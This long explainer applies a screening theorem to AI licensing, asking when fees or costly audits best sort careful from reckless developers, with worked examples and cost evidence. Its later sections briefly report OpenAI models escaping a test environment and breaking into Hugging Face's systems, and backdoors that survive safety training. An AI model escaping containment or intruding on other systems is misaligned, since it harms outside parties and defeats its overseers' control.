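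The general proof works the same way. Yang supposes that a menu with a dip is optimal and finds the first place where allocations fall. If any allocation before the dip exceeds the highest one inside it, he lowers it to that level. This change loses no surplus and reduces information rents, so the regulator does strictly better and the original menu cannot have been optimal. Once allocations never fall as the type rises, the two-type argument about fees extends to the whole menu. Yang proves this for a finite list of types, then extends the result to a continuous range by approximating it with longer and longer lists.

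The proof needs all the downward constraints, not only those between neighbouring types. If the regulator compared the careful developer only with the middling one, it would conclude that it could charge 55 for the careful developer's strict licence. But the careful developer would then take the strict licence meant for the reckless developer, which costs 30. In *Screening Frontiers*, Yang repeats that the theorem fails if the regulator imposes only the constraints between neighbours, and extends the theorem to a redistributive government that has no direct stake in which type receives an allocation.

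Downward sufficiency does not depend on how common each type is. To set the fees, a regulator needs to know roughly how many developers are careful, but it can rule out burdens without knowing this. The theorem does require every developer to get the same payoff from declining. A higher type can always take a lower type's option and do at least as well with it, so if the lowest type is willing to participate, all the others are too. This would not follow if higher types had better alternatives.

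### Developers that differ in several ways

The argument so far assumes that developers that gain more from a licence always find audits easier. Positive correlation only requires that they tend to. Some high types may find an audit very hard, and the reconstruction could then fail when one of them considers posing as a low type that finds it easy.

Yang handles this by separating what a developer's audit cost has to do with θA from what it does not. Take the earlier case in which 60% of high types and 40% of low types could get through an audit for less than $5 million. Rank the high types by how easily they bear the audit, and rank the low types separately in the same way:

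| Rank within its own type | Low type | High type |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | Hard | Hard |
| Next 20% | Hard | Easy |
| Top 40% | Easy | Easy |

At any given rank, the high type finds the audit at least as easy as the low type does. If ε is the rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, then a developer's ability to bear the audit is

θB = F⁻¹(ε | θA)

where F is the distribution of that ability among developers with the same θA. The rank is independent of θA by construction, and positive correlation ensures that θB never falls as θA rises with the rank held fixed. Mathematicians call this a *monotone coupling*.

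If the regulator could see each developer's rank, it could do no worse than before, because it could ignore the extra information. Among developers of the same rank, a higher θA always goes with an audit that is at least as easy, so the reconstruction and the downward sufficiency theorem both apply. The best menu for each rank therefore has no burdens.

That menu is also the same for every rank, because without audits a developer's choice depends only on θA, and each rank contains the same mix of high and low types. The regulator can therefore offer it without knowing developers' ranks. A regulator that doesn't know the ranks can't do better than one that does, so this menu is optimal. This step again relies on keeping the cost of an audit separate from the value of a licence, because otherwise θB could still affect which licence a developer wanted.

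The argument would not work if the regulator saw the audit cost itself. If high and low types were equally common, 60% of the developers that found the audit easy would be high types. The regulator would learn something about θA and might set different fees for those developers. Its payoff would then be higher than any it could achieve without that information, so the comparison would prove nothing about the original problem.

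Yang points out that if every combination of characteristics is possible, a menu has to satisfy the same incentive constraints however common each combination is. Correlation therefore leaves the set of feasible menus unchanged but affects how much the regulator expects to gain from each, and so which constraints matter at the best one. This is why the theorem can tolerate some high types that find audits very hard.

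With several burdens, there is no single ranking from easy to hard. Yang relies on a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965. It guarantees that a suitable coupling exists if the whole list θB shifts upwards as θA rises, but it gives no formula for finding one. He takes this use of the theorem from Nima Haghpanah and Jason Hartline, who gave a condition for when a firm should sell its goods only as one complete bundle. Their condition follows from the multiplicative variant if a smaller bundle is treated as the complete bundle with a burden attached.

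The coupling also explains why the regulator cannot check burdens one at a time. In the earlier example with audits and testing, each low type that finds both easy would have to be matched with a high type that also finds both easy, but no high type does.

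## Is the safe developer the high type or the low type?

Yang's theorem ranks developers by how much they gain from the productive requirement and the permission that comes with it, not by how safe they are. Whether the careful or the reckless AI developer is the high type depends on what the regulator grants.

Suppose an audit is a pure burden, and careful developers find it easier because they keep good records, have already run most of the tests and have less to hide. If the regulator's licence requires costly safety work, the careful developer probably gains more from it, and audits are useless for sorting careful developers from reckless ones. But if the licence only permits deployment, the reckless developer may want it more, and audits can be useful.

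### A licence that demands safety work

A regulator could license any developer whose model reaches a fixed level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models regulation as a minimum of this kind. In the simplest version of the model, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system pays c·β² to reach safety level β. The paper studies how this company's choices interact with those of companies that adapt the system for particular uses, and finds that a weak minimum imposed only on the adapters can make the final product less safe. Everyone in the model knows c, so the regulator does not need to screen companies to learn their safety costs.

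If only the developer knows its cost parameter c, the regulator has a screening problem. Suppose c is 0.5 for the careful developer and 1.5 for the reckless one, so that a minimum safety level of 2 costs them $2 million and $6 million respectively. Raising the minimum to 3 would cost the careful developer another $2.5 million and the reckless one another $7.5 million. Single crossing holds because the same increase in safety costs the careful developer less.

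Suppose the regulator sets the minimum at 2. The two types of developer are equally common, and permission to deploy is worth 10 to each. After paying for safety, the careful developer has 8 left and the reckless one has 4, so the careful developer is the high type. The public gains 2 from each licensed developer, and the regulator counts a dollar of fees as a dollar of benefit.

Without burdens, the regulator chooses only a fee. At a fee of 4, both developers buy a licence and the regulator gets 6 from each, counting the public's gain. At a fee of 8, only the careful developer buys, so the regulator gets 10 from one developer and nothing from the other, an average of 5 per developer. The regulator therefore does best with a fee of 4, which leaves the careful developer an information rent of 4.

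A fee of 8 without an audit keeps the reckless developer out and gives the regulator an average payoff of 5. If every licence also required an audit that costs the careful developer 1 and the reckless one 3, the regulator would have to lower the fee to 7 to keep the careful developer. The reckless developer would still stay out, but the regulator's average payoff would fall to 4.5, because the audit replaces 1 of revenue with 1 of wasted staff time.

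The regulator could use this audit in other ways, but none of them beats the plain fee of 4:

| Menu | Careful developer's fee | Reckless developer's fee | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited licence for both | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Audited licence for the careful developer, unaudited for the reckless one | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Unaudited licence for the careful developer only | 8 | None | 5 |
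| Audited licence for the careful developer only | 7 | None | 4.5 |
| Audited licence for both | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The regulator can't get the reckless developer to choose an audited licence while the careful one chooses an unaudited licence. The reckless developer would choose the audited licence only if it were at least 3 cheaper, and that discount would be more than enough to attract the careful one too.

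The theorem predicts this result. The careful developer is the high type and finds the audit easier, so preferences are positively correlated. The surplus condition also holds, because licensing the careful developer creates a surplus of 10, while licensing the reckless one creates a surplus of 6.

### An audit that the careful developer finds harder

Suppose instead that the audit costs the careful developer 4 and the reckless one 1. This could happen if auditors spend most of their time interviewing safety researchers. A careful company may employ many safety researchers and lose weeks of their work, while a reckless company has few to interview.

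The regulator can now offer a licence for 3 with the audit or for 7 without it:

| Choice | Careful developer's payoff | Reckless developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 3 with the audit | 10 − 2 − 4 − 3 = 1 | 10 − 6 − 1 − 3 = 0 |
| Fee of 7 without the audit | 10 − 2 − 7 = 1 | 10 − 6 − 7 = −3 |
| No licence | 0 | 0 |

The careful developer is indifferent between the two licences, so the downward constraint holds with equality. The reckless developer would lose 3 by posing as careful, so the upward constraint holds strictly. Both developers do at least as well with their own licence as with none, though the reckless one is indifferent between the audited licence and no licence. Cutting both fees slightly, and the higher one by a little more, would break these ties.

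The regulator gets 5 from the reckless developer and 9 from the careful one, for an average of 7. That is 1 more than it could get without the audit.

As in the earlier example with two safety standards, the audit is useful on the reckless developer's licence, where it stops the careful developer from posing as reckless to get the lower fee. The careful developer's licence doesn't need an audit because its fee of 7 already keeps the reckless developer away.

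A regulator that could see each developer's type would charge the careful one 8 and the reckless one 4, for an average of 6. The audit therefore recovers half of what the regulator loses by not knowing who is careful. An audit a third longer would recover more. It would cost the careful developer 5.33 and the reckless one 1.33, so the regulator could charge 2.67 with the audit and 8 without it, for an average of 5.33. The careful developer would then have no rent left, and lengthening the audit further would only waste money.

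With the original audit, the regulator's gain comes from the careful developer, whose profit falls from 4 to 1. The reckless developer makes no profit with or without the audit, which uses up 1 unit of its resources. Total surplus falls, so the audit is worthwhile only if the regulator values fees more than developers' profits.

The audit menu can also discourage developers from becoming safer. Yang takes each developer's type as given, but a real company can invest in becoming more careful. Suppose a reckless developer could lower its safety costs to the careful developer's level by spending 2 on better methods. With a plain fee of 4, its profit before the cost of the investment would rise from 0 to 4, so it would invest. With the audit menu, its profit would rise only to 1, so it would stay reckless. A regulator that wants developers to become safer over time may therefore prefer to let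 careful developers keep the information rent, even though the audit would raise more money this year.

### Why a single employer needs no credentials

Yang's labour-market application has the same structure as the safety licence. A firm that is the only employer in its market wants to hire someone for a task. More able workers are worth at least as much to the firm as less able ones, and they find the task easier. The firm can also require a credential that takes effort to earn and adds nothing to the worker's output. Only the worker knows how able they are and how hard the credential would be for them to earn.

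Yang shows that if abler workers tend to find the credential easier, the firm can do without it and instead set a wage too low to attract less able workers. Suppose the task costs an able worker 2 and a less able worker 6, and the firm gains 10 from the first and 5 from the second. At a wage just above 2, only the able worker applies, and the firm keeps almost 8. If the firm also demands a credential that costs the able worker 1, it has to pay just over 3 and keeps less than 7.

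The surplus condition always holds in this application, because more able workers produce at least as much and find the work easier. Unlike an ordinary wage contract, the theorem lets the firm pay people it does not hire. Yang shows that the best contract pays them nothing, so this difference does not affect the result.

Educational credentials do work as a costly signal in Michael Spence's classic model, but in that model employers compete for workers, whereas here one employer sets the terms.

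A licence that demands safety work is like the job, and the careful developer is like the able worker, who finds the required work easier and probably finds the audit easier too. The regulator can use the fee as the firm uses the wage, even if it wants to keep the reckless developer out. Suppose the reckless developer's model would do 5 of harm to the public instead of 2 of good. A fee of 4 would yield an average of 2.5, while a fee of 8 would exclude the reckless developer and still yield 5. Adding the audit that costs the careful developer 1 would lower this to 4.5.

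### Permission that the reckless developer values more

Suppose the regulator grants permission to deploy without requiring any safety work. A developer that cuts corners may want this permission more than a careful one does. It may be in a greater hurry, or it may plan to release features that the careful developer would hold back.

An unsafe developer may believe that its model is harmless and so expect few accidents and lawsuits. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers who disagree about the risks of AI and a regulator who cannot observe their expectations. They find that taxes meant to make developers pay for the social cost of their models do not achieve the best outcome. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to release a model immediately or test it in a controlled setting, then use any test results to decide whether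 to release or withdraw it. Such a test is not a pure burden, because it produces information.

Suppose permission is worth 4 to the careful developer and 8 to the reckless one. The public again gains 2 from each, and the two are equally common. The best fee without an audit is still 4, and the regulator's average payoff is still 6. But the reckless developer is now the high type, so it keeps the rent of 4.

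If the audit again costs the careful developer 1 and the reckless one 3, the regulator can charge 3 for permission with the audit or 6 without it. The careful developer breaks even with the audit and would lose 2 without it. The reckless developer gets 2 either way (8 − 3 − 3 with the audit, 8 − 6 without). If the reckless developer pays the higher fee, the regulator's average rises to 6.5.

This audit was useless for the safety licence. The audit that was useful there, which costs the careful developer 4 and the reckless one 1, is useless here:

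| What the regulator grants | Best average without an audit | With an audit costing careful 1, reckless 3 | With an audit costing careful 4, reckless 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence that demands safety work | 6 | 6, audit unused | 7 |
| Permission to deploy | 6 | 6.5 | 6, audit unused |

The careful developer undergoes the audit, while the reckless one pays twice as much to avoid it. The audit is a pure burden, so sending auditors to the riskier company instead would not uncover anything. The menu still makes recklessness less profitable by cutting the reckless developer's rent from 4 to 2. In the licence case, the useful audit instead reduced the reward for being careful.

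The gain comes from letting the reckless developer pay to avoid the audit. If the regulator required everyone to be audited, it could charge at most 3 without losing the careful developer, and its average would fall to 5, which is worse than with no audit.

The regulator may nevertheless want to keep the reckless developer out, as the stairs kept out the high-risk insurance buyer. Permission is worth 4 more to the reckless developer than to the careful one, so the audit must cost the reckless developer at least 4 more. The original audit costs it only 2 more. If everyone had to undergo that audit and pay a fee of 3, the reckless developer would still apply and keep 2. An audit twice as long would cost the careful developer 2 and the reckless one 6, which is just enough of a difference. If the regulator then charged a fee of 2, the careful developer would apply and the reckless one would have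 nothing to gain by applying.

Excluding the reckless developer makes little sense if its model benefits the public. Suppose instead that the model does 7 of harm. A fee of 4 without an audit would yield an average of 1.5, and raising the fee would drive out the careful developer before the reckless one. The longer audit with a fee of 2 excludes the reckless developer and yields an average of 2.

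The regulator could do even better by also selling unaudited permission for 8, which exceeds the harm of 7. Its average would then be 2.5. If the harm were greater than 8, the regulator would not want to license the reckless developer at any fee the developer would pay, and the surplus condition would fail.

### A proposed menu for AI developers

Some people have already suggested sorting AI developers with a menu. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer wrote about regulators' lack of information in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (*Wall Street Journal*, March 2026). *WSJ Opinion*, a reader's summary of the article, criticizes current AI rules for imposing uniform compliance burdens that reveal nothing, and gives an example of a two-track menu.

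On the first track, a developer gives a certified auditor full access and faces lighter compliance in return. On the second, it can keep its secrets but is strictly liable for any harm, so it pays whether or not it was at fault. The penalties match the social cost of the harm. According to the summary, safe developers would choose the audit, because it is a small burden for them but would ruin a company with something to hide.

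This case resembles the permission case, because the careful developer undergoes the audit and the reckless one pays to avoid it. If the audit were purely a burden, it would be useful only if the reckless developer were the high type. The reckless developer may well be the high type here, since it would gain a lot from escaping liability.

However, the second track already charges developers according to the harm they do. Suppose the careful developer expects to pay 1 in damages and the reckless one 5. If both had to accept liability, each would pay for its own harm, and the regulator would not need to tell them apart. If the careful developer could instead undergo an audit costing 0.5, it would do so and save 0.5. But the expected harm of 1 would still occur, now uncompensated, and the audit would use up another 0.5. The audit track is therefore worth having only if the audit itself uncovers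 something useful or liability does not work as intended.

*WSJ Opinion* also notes that some companies, such as startups still learning about their systems, do not know their own type. No menu can get these companies to reveal it.

### How much harder the audit must be

Negative correlation alone does not make an audit useful. In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Bundling*, first posted in 2022, Yang gives an exact test of whether an audit is useful when developers differ in only one way and higher types always find the burden harder. The test can be interpreted simply in terms of selling developers the right to skip the burden.

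Suppose every developer must undergo an audit unless it buys an exemption, and the regulator sets the price that raises the most revenue. Now suppose the regulator instead sells permission to deploy with no audit, again at the price that raises the most revenue. Under some conditions on the shape of demand, the audit is useful if and only if fewer developers would buy the exemption than would buy permission. If there are several possible burdens or levels of permission, the test compares the exemption that the fewest developers would buy to the permission that the most would buy.

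Yang proves this for a continuous range of types, but the comparison also works in the permission example. An exemption from the audit is worth 1 to the careful developer and 3 to the reckless one. The regulator would earn an average of 1.5 per developer by charging 3 and selling to the reckless half, but only 1 by charging 1 and selling to everyone. It would therefore sell exemptions to half of developers but permission to all of them, so the audit is useful.

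With equal numbers of careful and reckless developers, the audit must cost the high type more than twice as much as the low type. If it cost the reckless developer only 1.8, pricing the exemption at 1.8 would bring in an average of 0.9 per developer, while pricing it at 1 would bring in 1. So the regulator would sell the exemption to everyone at the lower price, and the audit would be useless.

Whether the menu beats a plain fee also depends on the mix of developers. Suppose only a quarter are reckless, and the audit again costs safe developers 1 and reckless ones 3. Selling exemptions at 3 would bring in 0.75 on average, less than the 1 from selling them to everyone at 1. The menu that charges 3 with the audit and 6 without it would yield 5.75, less than the 6 from a plain fee of 4.

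Yang explains that a useful burden narrows the differences in what people will pay for a product. The audit lowers the value of permission from 4 to 3 for the careful developer and from 8 to 5 for the reckless one. The regulator can therefore sell permission with an audit to the careful developer, and the reckless one will be less tempted by that option than it would be without the audit.

This also means that an audit loses its power to sort developers if it becomes cheap for everyone. *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that progress in AI will reduce the cost of complying with AI regulation, and suggests that some rules could take effect only when AI can automate most of the work. Lower costs are good for useful safety rules, but if automation cut the audit costs in the permission example to 0.1 and 0.3, the regulator's gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.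 To keep using the audit for sorting, the regulator would have to find new ways to make it burdensome.

### When developers differ in both eagerness and safety costs

Real developers probably differ both in how much safety costs them and in how eager they are to deploy. In the licence example, permission was worth 10 to both developers, and the required safety work cost the reckless one 4 more than the careful one. If permission is still worth 10 to the careful developer, that developer remains the high type as long as permission is worth less than 14 to the reckless one.

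If the reckless developer values permission at 13, it has 7 left after paying for safety, compared with 8 for the careful developer. An audit that the careful developer finds easier is then still useless. If the reckless developer values permission at 16, it has 10 left and becomes the high type. Without an audit, the regulator's best option is to charge both developers 8, which gives it an average payoff of 10, including the public's gain. With the audit, which costs the careful developer 1 and the reckless one 3, the regulator can charge the careful developer 7 with the audit and the reckless one 10 without it. This raises the average payoff to 10.5.

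A regulator therefore has to compare the difference in eagerness between safe and unsafe developers with the difference in their safety costs. Even strong evidence that careful companies get through audits more easily does not help with this comparison.

The ranking can also change with the safety standard. If the minimum safety level rises from 2 to 3 and the reckless developer still values permission at 16, the safety work costs the careful developer 4.5 and the reckless one 13.5, leaving them with 5.5 and 2.5. The careful developer is then the high type again, and the audit is no longer useful. Tightening a safety standard may therefore remove the case for a burdensome audit.

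If the regulator offered licences at both safety levels, neither developer would be the high type at both. The reckless developer would gain more than the careful one from the licence with the lower standard, but less from the one with the higher standard. Yang's theorem doesn't cover this menu because it assumes that a higher type gains at least as much as a lower type from every level of the productive requirement. The regulator would have to calculate the best menu from the actual numbers.

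Company size may also confuse the comparison. *Automated Compliance* points out that larger firms can bear compliance costs more easily than startups. If large companies also gain more from deployment, then across the industry, gains from deployment may correlate with ease of compliance for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. But size is not private information, so the regulator can offer different menus to large and small developers. For each menu, the relevant question is whether companies that gain more from a licence also find audits easier than similar-sized companies that gain less.

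## How the trade-off between safety and capability shapes the correlation

In the example of a licence that demands safety work, the careful developer paid 2 to meet the safety standard and 1 to get through the audit, while the reckless one paid 6 and 3. These figures were assumptions, but there is a reason to expect the two costs to rise together. Safety work, audits and evaluations all take researchers, computing power and time that a developer could otherwise use to make its models more capable. A company that loses a lot by moving an engineer to the safety team will also lose a lot when that engineer spends the week answering an auditor's questions.

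### One scarce resource

Let λ be the monetary value to a developer of the capability it gets from one unit of this shared resource. If a safety standard takes s units and a burden takes a units, safety costs the developer λs and the burden costs it λa. With s = 2 and a = 1, a developer with λ = 1 pays 2 for safety and 1 for the burden, and a developer with λ = 3 pays 6 and 3, as in the example.

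Suppose that s and a are the same for every developer, so that λ is the only thing the regulator cannot observe. If permission to deploy is worth v to everyone, a licence that requires safety work is worth v − λs. Developers with a low λ gain the most from this licence and also find the burden easiest, because λa is small. Preferences are therefore positively correlated whatever values s and a take. As long as the surplus condition also holds, a regulator that can charge a fee gains nothing by adding burdens.

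But λ may also affect what permission is worth, since a developer with very productive researchers and computers probably has a better model to release. Suppose that each extra unit of λ adds k to the value of permission. The licence is then worth

v + kλ − λs = v + (k − s)λ

If k is smaller than s, developers with a low λ still gain the most, and burdens are still useless. If k is larger than s, developers with a high λ gain the most, although they find burdens hardest, and a burden might help. In the earlier case where permission was worth 10 to the careful developer and 16 to the reckless one, k was 3. The reckless developer therefore had the higher λ when s was 2, and the careful developer had the higher λ when s was 4.5.

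A regulator that grants permission without requiring safety work sets s to zero. Any positive k then makes the reckless developer the high type, and an audit could be useful, depending partly on how quickly the value of permission rises with λ. Suppose permission is worth 4 to the careful developer and 12 to the reckless one, in proportion to λ, and the audit again costs them 1 and 3. The audit then takes a quarter of the value from each.

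As in the earlier comparison of shares, such an audit cannot raise revenue. It could when permission was worth 4 and 8, because it then took 25% of the value from the careful developer and 37.5% from the reckless one.

### What could break the link

Some developers may need more units than others for the same audit. A careful laboratory with no compliance staff might have to build its record-keeping from scratch, while a large, reckless company may already have a department for this. If the audit takes 4 units from the careful laboratory (λ = 1) and a third of a unit from the reckless company (λ = 3), it costs them 4 and 1. With these costs, the audit was useful even for the licence that required safety work. But because the careful laboratory's λ is only a third of the reckless company's, the audit costs the laboratory more only if it takes more than three times as many units from the laboratory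 as from the company.

Safety work and burdens may also draw on different resources. An audit might mostly occupy lawyers, and a company can hire more lawyers without slowing its research. Or a careful laboratory might have plenty of safety researchers but little computing power, while a reckless one has the opposite. If a unit of computing power is worth 4 to the careful laboratory and 1 to the reckless one, an evaluation that uses one unit burdens the careful laboratory four times as much. This evaluation could help sort the two even if an audit that took up researchers' time would not.

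A developer may have a low λ because it is rich and has staff to spare, not because it does little harm. A small, conscientious rival may have no one to spare, so a licence that demands safety work would be easier for the rich company to get. Burdens would still be useless, because λ would still determine both costs, but the regulator would be sorting companies by how much slack they have.

Developers' beliefs about safety can also matter. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers who divide computing power between safety and performance. They call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety takes a lot of computing power to achieve. Such a developer expects to need more computing power than a complacent rival to reach the same level of safety, so it may expect less profit from a licence that requires this level.

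Their model also suggests that taking away part of a shared resource can change how safe developers are. Safety in the model (the odds of avoiding a disaster) rises with the computing power used for safety and falls as the system becomes more capable. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and that a developer halves both amounts. If a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by 2%, the cut raises the odds of avoiding disaster by about 41%. If the same rise lowers safety by only 0.5%, the cut reduces those odds by about 16%. An evaluation requirement that grew with a developer's use of computing power would act much like a higher price for it, and could make developers either safer or less safe. If it made them safer, it would have social value and might not be a pure burden.

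The simple model also assumes that λ stays the same however much of the resource a developer gives up. In practice, a company will first move the people it can most easily spare. An audit would then be more burdensome alongside a strict safety standard, when those people are already busy, than alongside a basic one. Safety work could also make an audit less burdensome by producing records that the auditors need. Yang's theorem covers neither case, because it requires an audit to be equally burdensome for a given developer under every licence.

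### The measured cost of safety training

Researchers have measured part of the trade-off between safety and capability. They call the capability a model loses through safety training the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines the tax as how much a model's reasoning performance drops after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or improves.

The tax can differ greatly between models. In an experiment in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), researchers applied the same alignment method to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared their scores with the method turned off and turned up:

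| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

Qwen lost about seven times as many points in mathematics as Llama, for a somewhat smaller gain in truthfulness. A safety licence could use this kind of difference to sort developers. But Qwen also started with a higher score, and the companies behind these models might have chosen other methods that suited them better. The scores also don't show how much money a company would lose if its model got worse at mathematics.

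Larger models may need less safety work relative to their size. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) examined how much effort it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same safety target. In public data on Pythia, a family of small models, the computing power needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is model size. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computing power to reach that target.

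Canale also ran a pilot on Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed and close to zero for correcting false answers. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the exponent was too uncertain to classify. Safety training without knowledge of a backdoor's trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five model sizes. The effort grew faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones, and Canale draws no conclusion about frontier models.

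Anthropic's June 2026 release of the same model in two versions gives a more direct view of the frontier. Claude Fable 5, the public version, sends risky-looking requests to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, lacks some of these safeguards. Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never involved the older model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

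Independent tests suggest that how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness depends on what customers want to do. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index when the older model answered the blocked questions, and 74.92% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures cut the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Safeguards like these might do little harm to a developer that sells mostly to law firms but a great deal to one that sells to biologists.

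Some evidence also suggests that safety work and outside testing compete with other work for staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the launch, the company transferred people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It later promised the US government technical staff to work alongside its evaluators, and significant computing power for testing and research. The company did not say what those people would otherwise have done, so λ remains unknown.

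Carelessness can use up the same resources. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident had temporarily slowed its model development. A developer that accounts for such accidents will find that safety work takes fewer resources on balance.

Technical progress may further reduce the capability that developers lose by making models safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several methods meant to preserve a model's reasoning, such as leaving the parameters most important to reasoning unchanged during safety training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic data to the usual training mix and reported only a marginal effect on general capabilities. They argue that developers are more likely to adopt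 methods that are simple to implement and sacrifice little capability. If every developer adopted such methods, they would give up less capability for safety, but the differences in cost that a licence relies on to separate developers would also shrink.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which safety investment never makes an AI model less useful. Developers can mix in training data that preserves the model's abilities, so safety costs them only the money for data and training. Tsoy's analysis covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks. Even so, if safety were mostly a matter of buying data, its cost would be only weakly related to how hard a developer would find an audit. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety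 and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### What audits take from a developer

Frontier developers have only recently let outsiders examine their internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such assessments. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents. That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

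These figures cover the evaluators' time. The developer also has to vet its visitors, provide them with computers and a supervised workspace, and escort them to sensitive systems. Charnock and colleagues expect this to take time from engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers, but don't estimate the hours. They think the benefits would substantially outweigh the burden, and that evaluators would probably be under more strain than developers because so few organisations can do the work.

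The shared-resource model fits engineers better than lawyers or security guards. If auditors mainly need the people who build the monitoring systems, a developer that is short of such people will find both the audit and the safety work hard to staff. If auditors mainly need someone to arrange access and check contracts, the link between the two burdens is weaker. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the assessment, which would reduce the demand on researchers and could weaken the link further.

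An audit also burdens developers in ways that have little to do with staff. Evaluators may learn trade secrets, which are worth most to the company with the best methods, whether or not it is careful. They may also find something embarrassing or unlawful, which is a greater worry for a reckless developer. If developers compete for a licence that demands safety work, the reckless developer is the low type. The second worry then makes audits even harder for the low type, so they remain useless as a burden for separating developers. If the regulator instead sells permission to eager developers, the same worry makes it more likely that an audit could separate them.

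Existing assessments are a poor guide to how much a compulsory audit would burden a developer. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one expert said that outside testers have to stay on good terms with a company because access is voluntary, and blamed this for short testing windows and limited access. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would take far more of a developer's staff time than a visit of six days or three weeks.

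### What evaluations take from a developer

Standard evaluations are expensive for outsiders but cheap for frontier developers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at about $800. One pass through a software benchmark can cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in *EarlyEval* (2026), and a development cycle may involve dozens of passes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left out one model on one benchmark because the run was expected to cost about $20,000.

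The whole leaderboard, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times for more reliable results would raise this to about $320,000. That is roughly $36,000 per model, or less than 0.1% of the article's figure of $50 million to $100 million for training a frontier model. A requirement this expensive might stop a university from testing models, but it would not keep any frontier developer, careful or reckless, from applying for a licence.

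Testing for dangerous capabilities can take much more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and estimated the length of the cybersecurity tasks they could complete 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length for the best models from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14 hours. In another test, a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software from scratch.

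Anthropic's prices give a rough idea of the cost. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written, so an attempt that used its full budget of 50 million tokens would cost between $500 and $2,500. Eight such attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost between $400,000 and $2 million. This is at most a few percent of the training cost, but a regulator could ask for many more tasks or repeat them for every version of a model.

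A developer running its own model doesn't pay these prices. Instead, it gives up whatever else it could have done with the same computers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to restrict subscribers' access until it had enough capacity, so using computing power for evaluations might have left less for paying customers. A rival with idle computers would lose little more than the electricity. Compute-heavy evaluations may therefore be hardest for the developers whose models are most in demand, which are also likely to gain a lot from permission to deploy. That would be a negative correlation, and could make evaluations more useful than audits for sorting developers by eagerness. This sorting would not show which developers were reckless, since customers may also want a careful developer's model.

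Most of the computing power in AISI's tests was not a wasteful burden, because the larger budgets revealed abilities that the smaller ones had missed. But on a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI is trying to find the smallest informative budget by checking when a model's performance stops improving. If a regulator knew that figure and still demanded ten times as much, the excess would be a wasteful burden.

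### What AI laws cost companies of different sizes

The most detailed cost estimates are for the European Union's AI Act, but they mainly cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and not frontier models. They also vary widely. When the European Commission proposed the law, it put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000. The Commission has since acknowledged that several of its original estimates may be too low, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models gives no cost figure.

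The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, states that the burden of compliance falls disproportionately on small and medium-sized companies and on slightly larger "small mid-caps". It would let small mid-caps use the simpler documentation already available to smaller companies. Niestadt reports that this would save them €2.5 million a year, out of savings of up to €429.5 million from the whole proposal. More than half of the proposal's savings would come from replacing a duty to train staff in the use of AI. These forecasts do not show what companies of each size actually pay. Better data may come later, since the Act's enforcement framework has been active only since 2 August 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026).

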